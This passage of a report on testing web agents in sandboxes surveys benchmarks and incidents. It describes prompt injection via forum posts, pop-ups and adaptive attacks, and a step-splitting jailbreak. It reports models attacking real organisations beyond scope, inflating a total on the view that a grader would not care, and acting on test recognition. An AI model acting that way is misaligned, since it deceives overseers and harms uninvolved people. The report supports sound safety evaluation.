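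An agent that trains in a sandbox can also raise its score without getting better on live sites, by learning the sandbox's quirks, such as a search box that always lists the right item first. Holding some sites out of training exposes quirks specific to one site, but not quirks that all the sites share because the same coding agent built them. Kar and colleagues' held-out sites come from the same generator as their training sites, which may be one reason the gain was slightly larger on those sites than on the live benchmarks.

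A sandbox could also measure agents very well but be useless for training, for instance if its tasks were so hard that the agent never earned a reward.

### The experiment that would settle it

To find out how well a sandbox predicts live results, testers need to run identical tasks on a live site and on a copy from the same date. WebHarbor's four-agent comparison probably comes closest so far, but it doesn't establish that the tasks and dates match. A full version could go like this:

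1. People who haven't seen the copies write about 300 tasks for live sites, including some that change data on test accounts.
2. The testers copy every site on the day of the test. Recording tools and coding agents are now fast enough for this.
3. They run several agents from different developers on both versions, in alternation, at least three times each.
4. They score both versions from the same evidence, which means screenshots and answers on both sides.
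5. They record blocked runs separately, and have people try the tasks on both versions.

*["LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target]* makes a related demand of any comparison between agents.

That 2026 paper calls for testing every agent with the same tasks, access rules, evaluator and budget, but acknowledges that live runs won't be identical.

Repeated runs are essential because, as Akkil and colleagues warn, an agent's result on a live site can change from one hour to the next. Two live runs of the same task will sometimes give different results. If a live run and a run on a sandboxed copy differ no more often than that, the copy predicts a live result about as well as another live run would.

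Three hundred tasks would be enough for a useful estimate of the average gap between sandbox and live scores. If an agent's result differs between the two versions on 20% of tasks, about equally in both directions, a single round gives that gap to within about 5 points. With 70 tasks, the margin would be about 10 points.

Robotics researchers already run paired tests like this. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a simulator whose scores correlated at 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard across eight robot control programs. Another simulator captured relative performance fairly well but underestimated absolute success, so in robotics too, accurate rankings don't guarantee accurate success rates.

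It also describes SureSim, a method that combines many simulated trials with a few paired real ones. A simple estimate of this kind for web agents would be

$$\hat{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} X_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j - X_j),$$

where $X$ is 1 if the agent succeeds on the copy and $Y$ is 1 if it succeeds on the live site. The first term is the score on a large set of $N$ sandbox tasks, and the second corrects it using $n$ tasks that the agent has done on both versions.

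If $X$ and $Y$ vary equally and have correlation $\rho$, then for large $N$ the variance of this estimate is $2(1-\rho)$ times the variance of an estimate from the $n$ live results alone. With $\rho = 0.8$, 70 paired tasks give the same precision as 175 live tasks alone. With $\rho$ below 0.5, adding the sandbox results makes the estimate less precise than using only the live results. SureSim's developers likewise found that extra simulated trials added no precision when the correlation was low.

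Testers can find $\rho$ for a web sandbox only by running the paired tasks, and $\rho$ will probably fall as the live site changes and the copy doesn't. They would therefore have to repeat the tasks from time to time or make a new copy.

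## What attack tests in a sandbox show about safety

Testers can compare a sandbox with live sites only on tasks that do no damage on the live sites, which rules out most safety tests. A tester checking whether an agent will harass someone on request needs a forum with a user it could target. If the test is whether a malicious comment can take control of an agent, somebody has to post the comment, and on a public site other people's agents might read it too. Some attacks end in actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a code repository.

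An attack on a forum hosted in a sandbox affects only database records, and a reset restores everything. Garg and colleagues claim that their REAL replicas eliminate safety risks because the setting is fully controlled, but this is true only if the agent can't reach other systems over the network.

### Three ways an agent can do harm

Safety tests for web agents look for three different failures:

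- Misuse: the agent carries out a harmful request from its own user.
- Injection: the user asks for something harmless, but content on the site misleads the agent. The usual method is prompt injection, which means placing text in content an agent reads in order to make it follow someone else's instructions.
- Rule-breaking: nobody intends any harm, but the agent breaks a rule during a legitimate task, for instance by deleting a customer record without asking.

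An agent that resists one kind of attack may still fail at another. *DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a framework for adding attacks to existing benchmarks and tested it on simulated customer service, which involves no browser. Malicious airline customers succeeded in 29.3% of runs against GPT-4o and 2.7% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the attacker instead controlled a shop's product catalogue, attacks succeeded in 34.8% of runs against GPT-4o and 39.1% against Claude.

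### Harmful requests

*SafeArena* (Tur, Meade and colleagues, 2025) tests misuse on modified copies of WebArena's four main sites. The changes give agents content they need to carry out harmful requests. For example, *SafeArena* adds forum sections on politics and Covid-19 and lists illegal drugs among the shop's products.

The benchmark has 250 harmful tasks, 50 each on misinformation, harassment, illegal activity, cybercrime and social bias. Each has a harmless twin with similar wording that requires similar skills. In one pair, the agent writes to a shop owner, either to blackmail them or to thank them for a discount. An agent that sends the thanks but not the threat is probably unwilling rather than unable. The normalized safety score uses this comparison:

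$$\text{NSS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i R(S_i)\,R(H_i)}{\sum_i R(S_i)},$$

where $R$ is 1 if the agent completes a task and 0 if it doesn't, $S_i$ is a harmless task and $H_i$ is its harmful twin. Of the harmless tasks that the agent completed, it gives the share whose harmful twin the agent did not complete.

| Model | Refused harmful tasks | Normalized safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.0% | 55.0% |
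| GPT-4o | 31.4% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.0% | 35.7% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 11.4% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.7% | 21.5% |

The score doesn't fully distinguish a model that won't do a task from one that tries and fails. Qwen2-VL refused almost nothing but still scored 21.5%, so roughly that much of a score can come from failed attempts. Llama refused about a third as often as GPT-4o and scored slightly higher.

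These models all date from 2024, and their refusals were easy to get around. A person split 49 requests that Claude had refused into innocent-looking steps and gave Claude one step at a time. Claude carried out all 49 requests, after 1.26 attempts on average. The refusal rate for direct requests is therefore a poor guide to what a determined user could get a model to do.

The paper gives two completion rates for GPT-4o on harmful tasks, 34.7% in the abstract and 22.8% in the conclusion. The lower rate comes from programmed checks on all 250 harmful tasks. The higher one seems to come from using a language model to grade only the 150 that people wrote by hand. It matches 52 of 150 tasks but can't be a share of 250, since 86 tasks would be 34.4% and 87 would be 34.8%.

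Tur and colleagues warn that their checks have only "positive predictive power". The checks can confirm a particular harm but may miss an abusive message that the agent posts in the wrong place. The tasks are also explicit about their harmful purpose. A request to delete all of one user's posts would be harder to judge, because it could be either moderation or harassment, and the agent would have to read the posts to tell which.

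### Planted instructions

The result of an injection test depends heavily on how much control the attacker has. Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) object in *WASP* to earlier tests in which the attacker controls the whole page, because someone who controls a shop's checkout page can collect card numbers without hijacking an agent. In their test, the attacker is an ordinary user of the hosted forum or GitLab site, who can write posts, issues and comments but can't change the layout or create pop-ups.

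WASP combines 21 attacker goals, such as deleting a project or giving the attacker access to it, with two easy user tasks per site and two ways of presenting the injected text. This makes 84 tests. A language model judges whether the text diverted the agent from its task, and a program checks the site's final state to see whether the attacker got what they wanted.

| Agent | Diverted | Attack completed | User's task completed |
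|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1, text | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshots, defensive prompt | 50.0% | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o, text and screenshots, defensive prompt | 22.6% | 1.2% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o, text, defensive prompt | 16.7% | 0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, text | 53.6% | 0% | 29.8% |

The planted text diverted GPT-4o mini in more than half of the tests, but the agent never finished what the attacker wanted. Evtimov and colleagues call this "security through incompetence". When they reviewed GPT-4o's runs by hand, they found that diverted agents often clicked on irrelevant things, while some went back to the user's task.

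Some attacks fail only because the agent isn't capable enough to finish them, and this protection disappears as agents improve. The agents in WASP completed 2% to 21% of ordinary WebArena tasks on the same two sites, whereas Kim and colleagues report 67.9% on most of WebArena for a 2026 model. If a current agent were as easy to divert as o1, it would probably finish far more of the attacks. Current agents may also be much harder to divert, but the low attack completion rates from 2025 are not evidence of that.

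DoomArena allows for a stronger attacker, who buys advertising space on the site. DoomArena's software runs between the agent and the test site and inserts the attack into what the agent receives. Testers use a configuration to specify the part of the site to attack, the attack and the rule for counting it as a success, so they can reuse one attack on many benchmarks. Boisvert and colleagues used banners and pop-ups containing text that is invisible to people but appears in the accessibility tree. They tested agents on 114 tasks in WebArena's forum and 192 in its shop.

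Pop-ups succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 88.5% of the forum tasks and 42.7% of the shop tasks. Banners worked best against GPT-4o on the forum and against Claude in the shop. An attack success rate from one or two sites is therefore a poor estimate for sites in general.

Testers also need to report how often the agent completes the user's task under attack. Boisvert and colleagues added a second model that watches for attacks and aborts the run when it detects one. On the forum, this cut the success rate of banner attacks on GPT-4o from 80.7% to zero, but the agent's success rate on users' tasks also fell from 11.4% to zero.

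A visible pop-up can be just as effective. In 2025, *WAREX* used its proxy to insert a pop-up offering a prize into all 112 REAL tasks. Its button led to an unrelated website. GPT-4o clicked the button in 97.3% of tasks, GPT-OSS in 98.2% and Qwen2.5-VL in 86.6%. Some agents then tried to continue the task on the new site, and one typed "laptop" into its search bar.

These are older models, and the design may have left them few options. For each model, the runs where the agent clicked and the runs where it immediately declared the task infeasible add up to exactly 112, so no agent seems to have closed the pop-up and carried on. *WAREX*, however, reports that agents usually handle pop-ups with a close button correctly. The result shows that agents tend to click rather than give up, but it is weaker evidence of how they would respond to a pop-up they could dismiss.

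### Rules broken during ordinary work

An agent that deletes the right customer record without asking has completed its task but may have broken a company rule. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) attaches such rules to 375 tasks. Of these, 197 use WebArena's GitLab site, eight use its shop admin panel, and 170 use SuiteCRM, open-source software for managing customer records, which the team ran in Docker on a local machine. The 3,057 rules include asking before an irreversible action, staying out of certain pages and not inventing data to fill in a form.

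The main score counts a task only if the agent completes it and breaks no rule:

$$\text{CuP} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t\,\mathbf{1}\!\left[\sum_d V_d^t = 0\right],$$

where $C_t$ is 1 if the agent completes task $t$ and $V_d^t$ is the number of rules of type $d$ that it breaks on the way. Three agents, all running on GPT-4o, completed 24.3% of tasks on average but only 15.0% without a violation. About 38% of their completed tasks therefore broke at least one rule. The score fell from 18.2% on tasks with one active rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while the plain completion rate hardly changed.

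Weak agents can look safe here too. WebVoyager's agent completed 12.8% of tasks, and 10.3% without a violation, a much smaller drop than the other agents had. Levy and colleagues attribute this to the agent seldom reaching the pages where the rules apply.

When an agent asks for permission, a simulated user always approves. The benchmark can therefore measure whether an agent asks before deleting something, but not whether it stops when the user says no.

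### Linked sites and attackers who adapt

WebArena's sites don't interact, so a malicious forum post can't do much to the user's email. On the real web, an agent may be logged in to both. Zoo, a simulated web by Grinstead, Kerschbaumer and colleagues, connects several applications in one network. Their ICLR 2026 paper, *From the Wild Web to the Zoo*, lists email, identity management, online shopping, collaboration tools and web analytics. Testers can inspect everything stored on the servers and reset the whole network to the same starting state, so they can trace an attack that begins in one application and does damage in another.

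Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026), in *MUZZLE*, use Zoo to test agents against an attacker who adapts. They argue that fixed attack texts in hand-picked places miss much of what a real attacker would try. Their system works in three phases:

1. It runs the agent on a harmless task and ranks the parts of the pages that the agent pays attention to and that an attacker could edit.
2. It writes an instruction for the most promising place and refines it using the agent's responses.
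3. It runs the whole task again with the instruction in place. If the attack fails, the system works out why and changes the text or the location.

The system reads the traffic between a local copy of the agent and its language model to develop an attack. The attacker then needs only an ordinary user account or their own website to carry it out.

MUZZLE found 44 successful attacks on four applications, using two agent designs and three language models. Three of the attacks crossed from one application to another, so tests that run each site separately could not have found them. The count shows that these agents had many weaknesses, but it is not a failure rate and doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would run into one.

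An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts allowed, because an adaptive attacker is more likely to succeed if it can try more times. *Conartist* (2026), which studies attacks on computer-using agents, limits its own adaptation of MUZZLE to three attempts per case. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.05$, that is 14% for three attempts and 92% for fifty. Real attempts aren't independent, so an attacker that learns from its failures should do better than these figures, and one that repeats itself should do worse.

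### Why a replay can't show what an attack would have done

A recording contains only the results of actions that somebody took while making it, and a responsible tester won't delete a stranger's project to record the result. If an agent in a replay tries to delete the project, the recording has no response to match its request. The log shows that the agent sent the request, which is good evidence that it was willing to delete the project, but not whether the real server would have deleted it, refused or asked for a password first.

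Replays also lack the later steps of an attack. In one WASP attack, the agent adds the attacker to a project and then exports the project. In a replay, the first request would probably get an error, and the agent might give up before the export. A tester who counts only completed attacks would record this run as safe.

A looser matching rule or a synthetic response would keep the run going, but the agent would see either the result of a different action or what the tester assumed would happen.

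Replay is still useful for tests that end with the agent's first wrong step, such as checking whether it follows a planted instruction at all. The tester needs a site that updates its state in response to the agent's actions to test anything after that step.

### Which way the errors go

The rate of real harm from injections is roughly a product of four factors:

$$h = e \cdot d \cdot c \cdot u.$$

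Here $e$ is the share of live runs in which the agent encounters an attack, $d$ is the chance that the attack diverts the agent, $c$ is the chance that a diverted agent finishes what the attacker wants, and $u$ is the chance that nothing on the site stops the harm. An injection test measures $d$ and $c$. It sets $e$ to 1 by planting the attack in the agent's path, and it usually sets $u$ close to 1 by leaving out the site's defences. For o1 in WASP, $d$ was 0.86 and $c$ was about 0.2.

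Sandboxes lack some of the defences that real sites have, which makes the measured risk too high. A spam filter would remove some malicious posts before any agent read them, which lowers $e$. A fraud check might hold a suspicious payment, and a confirmation code sent to the user's phone would let the user intervene. Both lower $u$. A hosted application keeps any confirmation pages that belong to its software, but no one checks its payments for fraud. In SafeArena, the agents also had every permission that a task required, and the shop sold drugs that most real shops don't stock.

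Measured risk also rises when a test assumes that the attacker knows more than is realistic. WASP assumes in its main results that the attacker knows what the user asked for. Generic planted text diverted GPT-4o in 7.1% of tests, compared with 22.6% in the main results, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 32.1%, compared with 50.0%.

Attackers who don't adapt make the measured risk too low, because $d$ then reflects only the texts the testers wrote. Testing on only a few sites has a similar effect because it misses weaknesses that depend on other sites, although one unusually vulnerable site can raise the average. Short sessions miss harm that takes time to develop, such as when an agent reads a malicious message early on and acts on it an hour later. They also give an agent fewer chances to break a rule. Levy and colleagues suspect that their agents rarely broke the rules about forbidden pages because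 those rules apply late in long tasks, and the agents seldom got that far.

There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, and they affect some measurements more than others. A site's defenses affect how often agents complete harmful tasks more than how often they attempt them, because a spam filter could block an abusive post without changing whether the agent tries to submit it. Tur and colleagues report that GPT-4o attempted or completed 68.7% of harmful requests, which is probably a better guide to its behavior on a real forum than either of its completion rates.

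### What a clean result allows

Suppose an agent gets through 300 attack runs without a single failure. If its true failure rate in the sandbox is $p$ and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The highest rate that is still compatible with it at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

The tester can therefore say that the agent fails in at most about 1% of such runs. A common shortcut for this bound is to divide 3 by the number of runs.

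The step to live sites needs another number. Let $s$ be the share of live situations that the sandbox represents, in the sense that the agent fails at the same rate in both. If nothing is known about the other situations, the agent could fail in all of them, so the live failure rate $L$ satisfies

$$L \le s\,p_{\max} + (1-s).$$

If $s$ were 80%, for example, the bound would be $0.8 \times 0.0099 + 0.2 \approx 0.21$, so 300 clean runs would rule out only live failure rates above about 21%. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test would not show that.

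The table gives the upper bound on the live failure rate for other numbers of clean runs and other assumed values of $s$:

| Clean runs | Bound in the sandbox | Live bound, $s$ = 80% | Live bound, $s$ = 95% | Live bound, $s$ = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 3.5% | 22.8% | 8.3% | 4.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 20.8% | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20.1% | 5.1% | 1.1% |

At 80%, doing ten times as many runs improves the live bound by less than one point. The tester would learn more by adding new kinds of sites and attacks, or by running harmless versions of the tests on live sites with test accounts.

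The sandbox bound is often too low, because attack runs are rarely independent. GPT-4o with text input and a defensive prompt had no completed attacks in WASP's 84 tests, which would give a bound of 3.5%. But those tests cover only 21 attacker goals, with four tests each. If the four tests of each goal always had the same outcome, there would be only 21 independent results, and the bound would rise to 13%. The agent was also diverted from its task in 16.7% of the tests, so it had no failures only if failure is defined strictly, as a completed attack.

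The live bound also treats $s$ as fixed. It might be fixed for accidents, but an attacker can look for situations the sandbox left out. If 80% of ordinary browsing resembles the sandbox but most attackers work in the other 20%, the sandbox represents much less than 80% of the attacks the agent will encounter. The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests and in real use, but it may not if it can recognise the test.

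## Agents that recognise a test, and tests that reach real systems

Copies of websites give an agent many cues that it is in a test:

- The address. WebArena's shop normally runs on port 7770 of the tester's own machine, and public shops don't have addresses like that.
- The names. Agents in REAL shop at Omnizon and book rides with Udriver.
- The dates. WebArena dates from 2023, so the newest posts on its forum are about three years old.
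- The lack of other people. A new account has an empty inbox and no past orders, and nobody answers its messages.
- The gaps. A cache miss can leave a broken page, and a replica may have links that lead nowhere.
- The products. Five kettles that each fail exactly one of the user's conditions look more like a puzzle than a shop.

An agent can only notice what is in its observation, so one that never receives the page's address can't react to the port number.

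The task itself can also suggest to a model that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), separates recognition caused by the task from recognition caused by the environment. The first kind may be unavoidable, because many of the risks that AISI tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably don't give to models yet. For example, a request to blackmail a shop owner looks like a test however realistic the website is.

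### Careless or on its best behaviour

An agent that concludes the shop is fake may click Place Order without asking, since nobody will pay for the kettle or ship it, and the test then overstates the danger. If the agent concludes instead that somebody is checking its conduct, it may ask for permission that it wouldn't seek in ordinary use, so the test understates the danger. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) therefore measure the two conclusions separately in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, an AISI study of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and several other models.

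*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) found that several models refused security-testing requests when a practice page had a real-looking address but carried them out when the address was local. A misuse test on locally hosted sites might therefore overstate the harm the same requests would cause on public ones.

*OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reproduces the conditions of a test in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In one run, the model GLM 5.2 couldn't get a file it needed because of a broken connection. It concluded that the task was artificial and then tried approaches outside its instructions. A cache miss in a replay could plausibly have the same effect. However, the paper doesn't present recognising a test as the main cause of such behaviour.

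### How often agents recognise a test

The measurements below come from research agents, cybersecurity challenges and robot control, so they are only a rough guide to browser agents.

Testers can measure whether an agent recognises a test by searching its reasoning for remarks about being in one, but this misses anything the agent doesn't write down. They can also ask a model to tell test records from real ones, but the model may never use this ability during a task. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats the first measure as a lower bound on recognition and the second as probably closer to an upper bound.

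A model can be good at telling tests from real use but seldom mention that it might be in a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results from AISI, which ran the model as an AI research agent. Opus 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.8% of runs. When AISI showed it pairs of records, one from real use and one a synthetic reproduction, it picked the real one 95% of the time, compared with 72% for the older Opus 4.7 and 50% for guessing.

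Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the others. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards, it identified the run as such a test 45% of the time.

The same study shows how test recognition can make a comparison between models hard to interpret. Mythos 5 reached the last stage of an attack on an out-of-scope target in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and none for Opus 5.5. The newer Anthropic models also recognised the test much more often. Their lower attack rates could mean that they are safer or that they are better at noticing a test, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell which.

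### How much recognition changes a result

*SayDo* (2026) tests models that control robots in simulation, and compares runs where the model wrote that it suspected a test with runs where it did not. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the first group and 39% of the second. This is only a correlation, since the runs that raised suspicion may have differed in other ways. In one run, the model wrote that the environment was simulated and that refusing might be the "correct" answer, but went ahead anyway.

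Other evidence suggests that recognising a test matters little. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments by Knecht and colleagues, who added remarks about being tested to the reasoning of open-weight models, or removed such remarks. These changes had at most small effects on the models' answers. But a model may still recognise a test after the remark is removed.

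Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 gives an example of a model recognising a test without showing it in its written reasoning. On an expense-checking task that never mentioned grading, an early version of the model counted one receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would note the overlap, but when researchers used a tool to translate its internal activity into short descriptions, these included "the grader likely won't care". The final answer had the inflated total and no note.

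A simple formula shows when all this matters. Let $r_1$ be the agent's failure rate when it suspects a test and $r_0$ its failure rate when it doesn't. Let $w_T$ be the share of test runs in which it suspects one, and $w_L$ the same share in real use. If nothing else differs between the two settings, the error in the test is

$$F_{\text{test}} - F_{\text{live}} = (w_T - w_L)(r_1 - r_0).$$

For DeepSeek's rates, $r_1 - r_0$ is −15 points. If the agent suspected a test in 6% of test runs and never in real use, the test would understate its failure rate by 0.9 points, which few testers would notice. At 90%, the understatement would be 13.5 points. The share $w_L$ isn't always zero, since some models' outputs also describe ordinary use as a simulation.

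### Replays and replicas as remedies

A replay removes several cues that an agent could use to recognise a test. The browser can show the real shop's address, and the page has the real products, ads and clutter. An agent can still detect the replay if it requests something that was not recorded, or if it notices the wrong date. Setting the browser's clock to the day of the recording keeps the pages consistent with one another, but a prompt that mentions today's date then reveals that the site is a copy.

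Replicas can have fewer gaps but contain more invented material. Yuan and colleagues reduce this problem in WebForge by filling their generated sites with images, product information and news text from live websites. A tester can also give a replica an ordinary-looking address on a private network and fill the user's account with old orders and messages. None of this helps if the agent can recognise the test from the task itself.

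The best evidence on whether realism can be improved comes from chat and coding tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues studied audits in which one model invents a situation and simulates the replies that another model gets. They had the simulating model write several versions of each step and kept the one that looked most like real use. They then asked the tested model to compare each audit with a real conversation. The share of audits that it ranked as more realistic rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8. Both models still usually ranked the real conversation as more realistic, whereas a model that couldn't tell them apart would do so only 50% of the time.

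The added realism also changed what the models did. In the original audits, Sonnet 4.6 tended to refuse because the harm was obvious. In the more realistic ones, it more often went along with harm that was part of routine work. Ahlqvist and colleagues also had somewhat less control over the more realistic audits, which drifted away from the behaviour they were meant to test.

To show that a copied website solves the problem, testers would need something like the following:

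1. Run the same harmless tasks on the live site and the copy on the same day, and ask the model which record is from the live site. An accuracy near 50% would mean that the copy gives little away.
2. Ask the agent after each run what the run was for, on both versions. The answers from the live site show how often it suspects a test when there's nothing to recognise.
3. Change one cue at a time, such as the address or the shop's name, and see whether the rate of unsafe actions changes.

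The third check is the most useful, because a cue that the agent notices doesn't harm the test unless it affects the agent's actions.

### Keeping a test off the internet

A sandbox can also fail as a safety test by letting the agent reach real systems. The basic protection is to block all connections from the test machines to the outside. The tester has to do this on the network, where the agent can't change it, because an instruction in the prompt works only if the agent follows it. The block also has to cover the test site's own servers, because software such as GitLab can send emails and notify other web addresses when a project changes.

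Blocking all internet access is often impractical, because the agent's software usually has to contact a language model on another company's servers, and REAL's replicas are on the internet. The tester can instead allow a short list of addresses and refuse all others. The risk of allowing an address depends on what a visitor can do there. A server that only supplies fonts carries little risk, but a public forum or code-hosting site lets the agent reach everyone who uses it.

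In a replay, a request that isn't in the cache should return an error instead of going to the live site. Before each batch of runs, testers should also try to load an outside page from every test machine, and not start the batch if the page loads. A log of blocked requests also shows where the agent tried to go.

### Three organisations breached during tests

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. The tests, described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), were cybersecurity evaluations, where the task is to break into a simulated system and find a hidden piece of data. Tasks in ordinary web benchmarks like WebArena give an agent much less reason to attack anything.

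The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but it was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided it. Neither company noticed until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past runs, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic found six runs in which a model had reached real organisations, the earliest in April. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by then hadn't detected the activity.

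Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Many of the reviewed runs may not have had an open connection, so this rate is a poor estimate of how often an agent with one would do the same.

Four of the six runs involved a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. When Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the simulated company, it targeted the real website instead. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real and continued anyway. Makers of replicas face a similar risk when they invent a shop's name, so they should check whether someone already owns a web address with that name.

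In another run, Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the calendar showed 2026 and partly because it didn't recognise the issuers of the sites' security certificates. Both the date and the certificates were genuine, and software it published ran on 15 real systems. An agent can therefore mistake a real site for a test as well as the reverse, and apparent signs of a test may only reflect gaps in its training data.

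The sixth run used an unreleased research model, which stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic finds this encouraging but warns that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

### 122 runs with the internet on

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a similar problem from the same month, also in a cybersecurity evaluation. But AISI had deliberately switched on internet access so that agents could download tools and work under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It had also turned off the model developers' filters against misuse.

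In 122 runs with seven models, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, spread across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. About 21% of Mythos 5's 43 runs contained such an action, compared with 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. No agent broke out of the sandbox. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but in several cases the only safeguard was an alert person.

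Some of these problems can arise in other web tests. One agent left public messages that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent. An item left in a shopping cart can affect later runs in the same way, but a tester can reset a sandboxed shop and can't reset the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. WebArena contains impossible tasks, some on purpose and some by accident, and an agent with an open internet connection could look for a solution outside the test site.

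AISI now requires testers to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also adding finer network controls, monitoring during runs, and checks that each task can be solved as intended.

Järviniemi and colleagues later used a simulation with no outside connection to examine the most serious run. They restarted Mythos 5 partway through and added information that its target was a real person with no part in the test. Even with 16 such additions, it continued in every run they sampled, although it usually said, when asked separately, that this would harm a real person. With an explicit note not to attack, it still continued in three of 25 runs. An agent's claim that "this is only a test" can therefore be an excuse rather than its reason for acting, so testers shouldn't discard a bad run because of that claim.

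### Realism against containment

Outside connections such as live maps, working links and a real email service make a copied site harder to recognise, but they also give the agent ways to harm people who never agreed to take part. Cutting these connections protects those people but leaves gaps that a suspicious agent may notice. Testers can fill some of the gaps by storing copies of outside images, fonts and scripts on the isolated network, but stored files can't replace interaction with other people.

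Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. But a prompt that lists what belongs to the test also reveals the test to the agent. Testers can partly solve this for web agents by presenting the limits as an ordinary work rule, since companies often restrict their agents to approved sites. This keeps the task realistic and also tests whether the agent obeys the rule. The network still has to enforce the same limits in case the agent breaks the rule.

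### Testing in stages

Testers don't have to settle for one compromise between realism and containment. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), a survey, describes how developers often move from small simulated settings to live use as an agent becomes more capable and trustworthy. For a web agent, the stages could look like this:

| Stage | What it can test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
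| Isolated copy | Attacks, deletions and purchases, over thousands of runs | Live defences, other people, pages the copy lacks |
| Live site, edited in the tester's browser | Reactions to misleading content on real pages | Changes that need access to the server |
| Live site with test accounts | Logins, messages between the accounts, checkout up to the last request | Payments, contact with strangers |
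| Limited real use | Ordinary tasks for a few users, who approve risky steps | Deliberate attacks, most rare failures |

*SusBench* (2025), an example of the second stage, tests how agents react to dark patterns, which are page designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. A browser extension adds 123 of these to pages on 55 live, purchase-related websites, for a total of 313 tasks. The additions appear only in the tester's browser.

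*How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) comes close to the third stage, with phone apps instead of websites. Its agents use real apps on controlled devices with accounts made for the benchmark, and the tasks exclude payments, orders and changes to accounts or permissions.

It makes sense to move an agent to live sites one type of action at a time. The agent can look up prices there long before it's allowed to buy anything, because a mistaken purchase may be hard to undo, while a bad search is easy to repeat. Before each step, the tester should decide what result would be reason to reverse it and who can stop a run in progress.

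Later stages can reveal failures that are too rare to show up reliably in a sandbox. Anthropic monitored Opus 5 during internal use and found that in fewer than 0.01% of its responses, the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, to get into a service illegitimately. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 runs, 300 sandbox runs have a 3% chance of including one.

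Watching 300 live tasks of ten minutes each takes a person 50 hours, and the whole series may have to be repeated for a new model or harness. Live testing can also burden site owners. *SentinelBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that monitor websites over long periods, uses synthetic sites partly because test traffic could strain live ones and conflict with their terms of service.

Staged testing also can't include live trials of the most dangerous actions, such as paying a fraudulent seller. Evidence about those actions has to come from the isolated copy, where the agent may still recognise the test.
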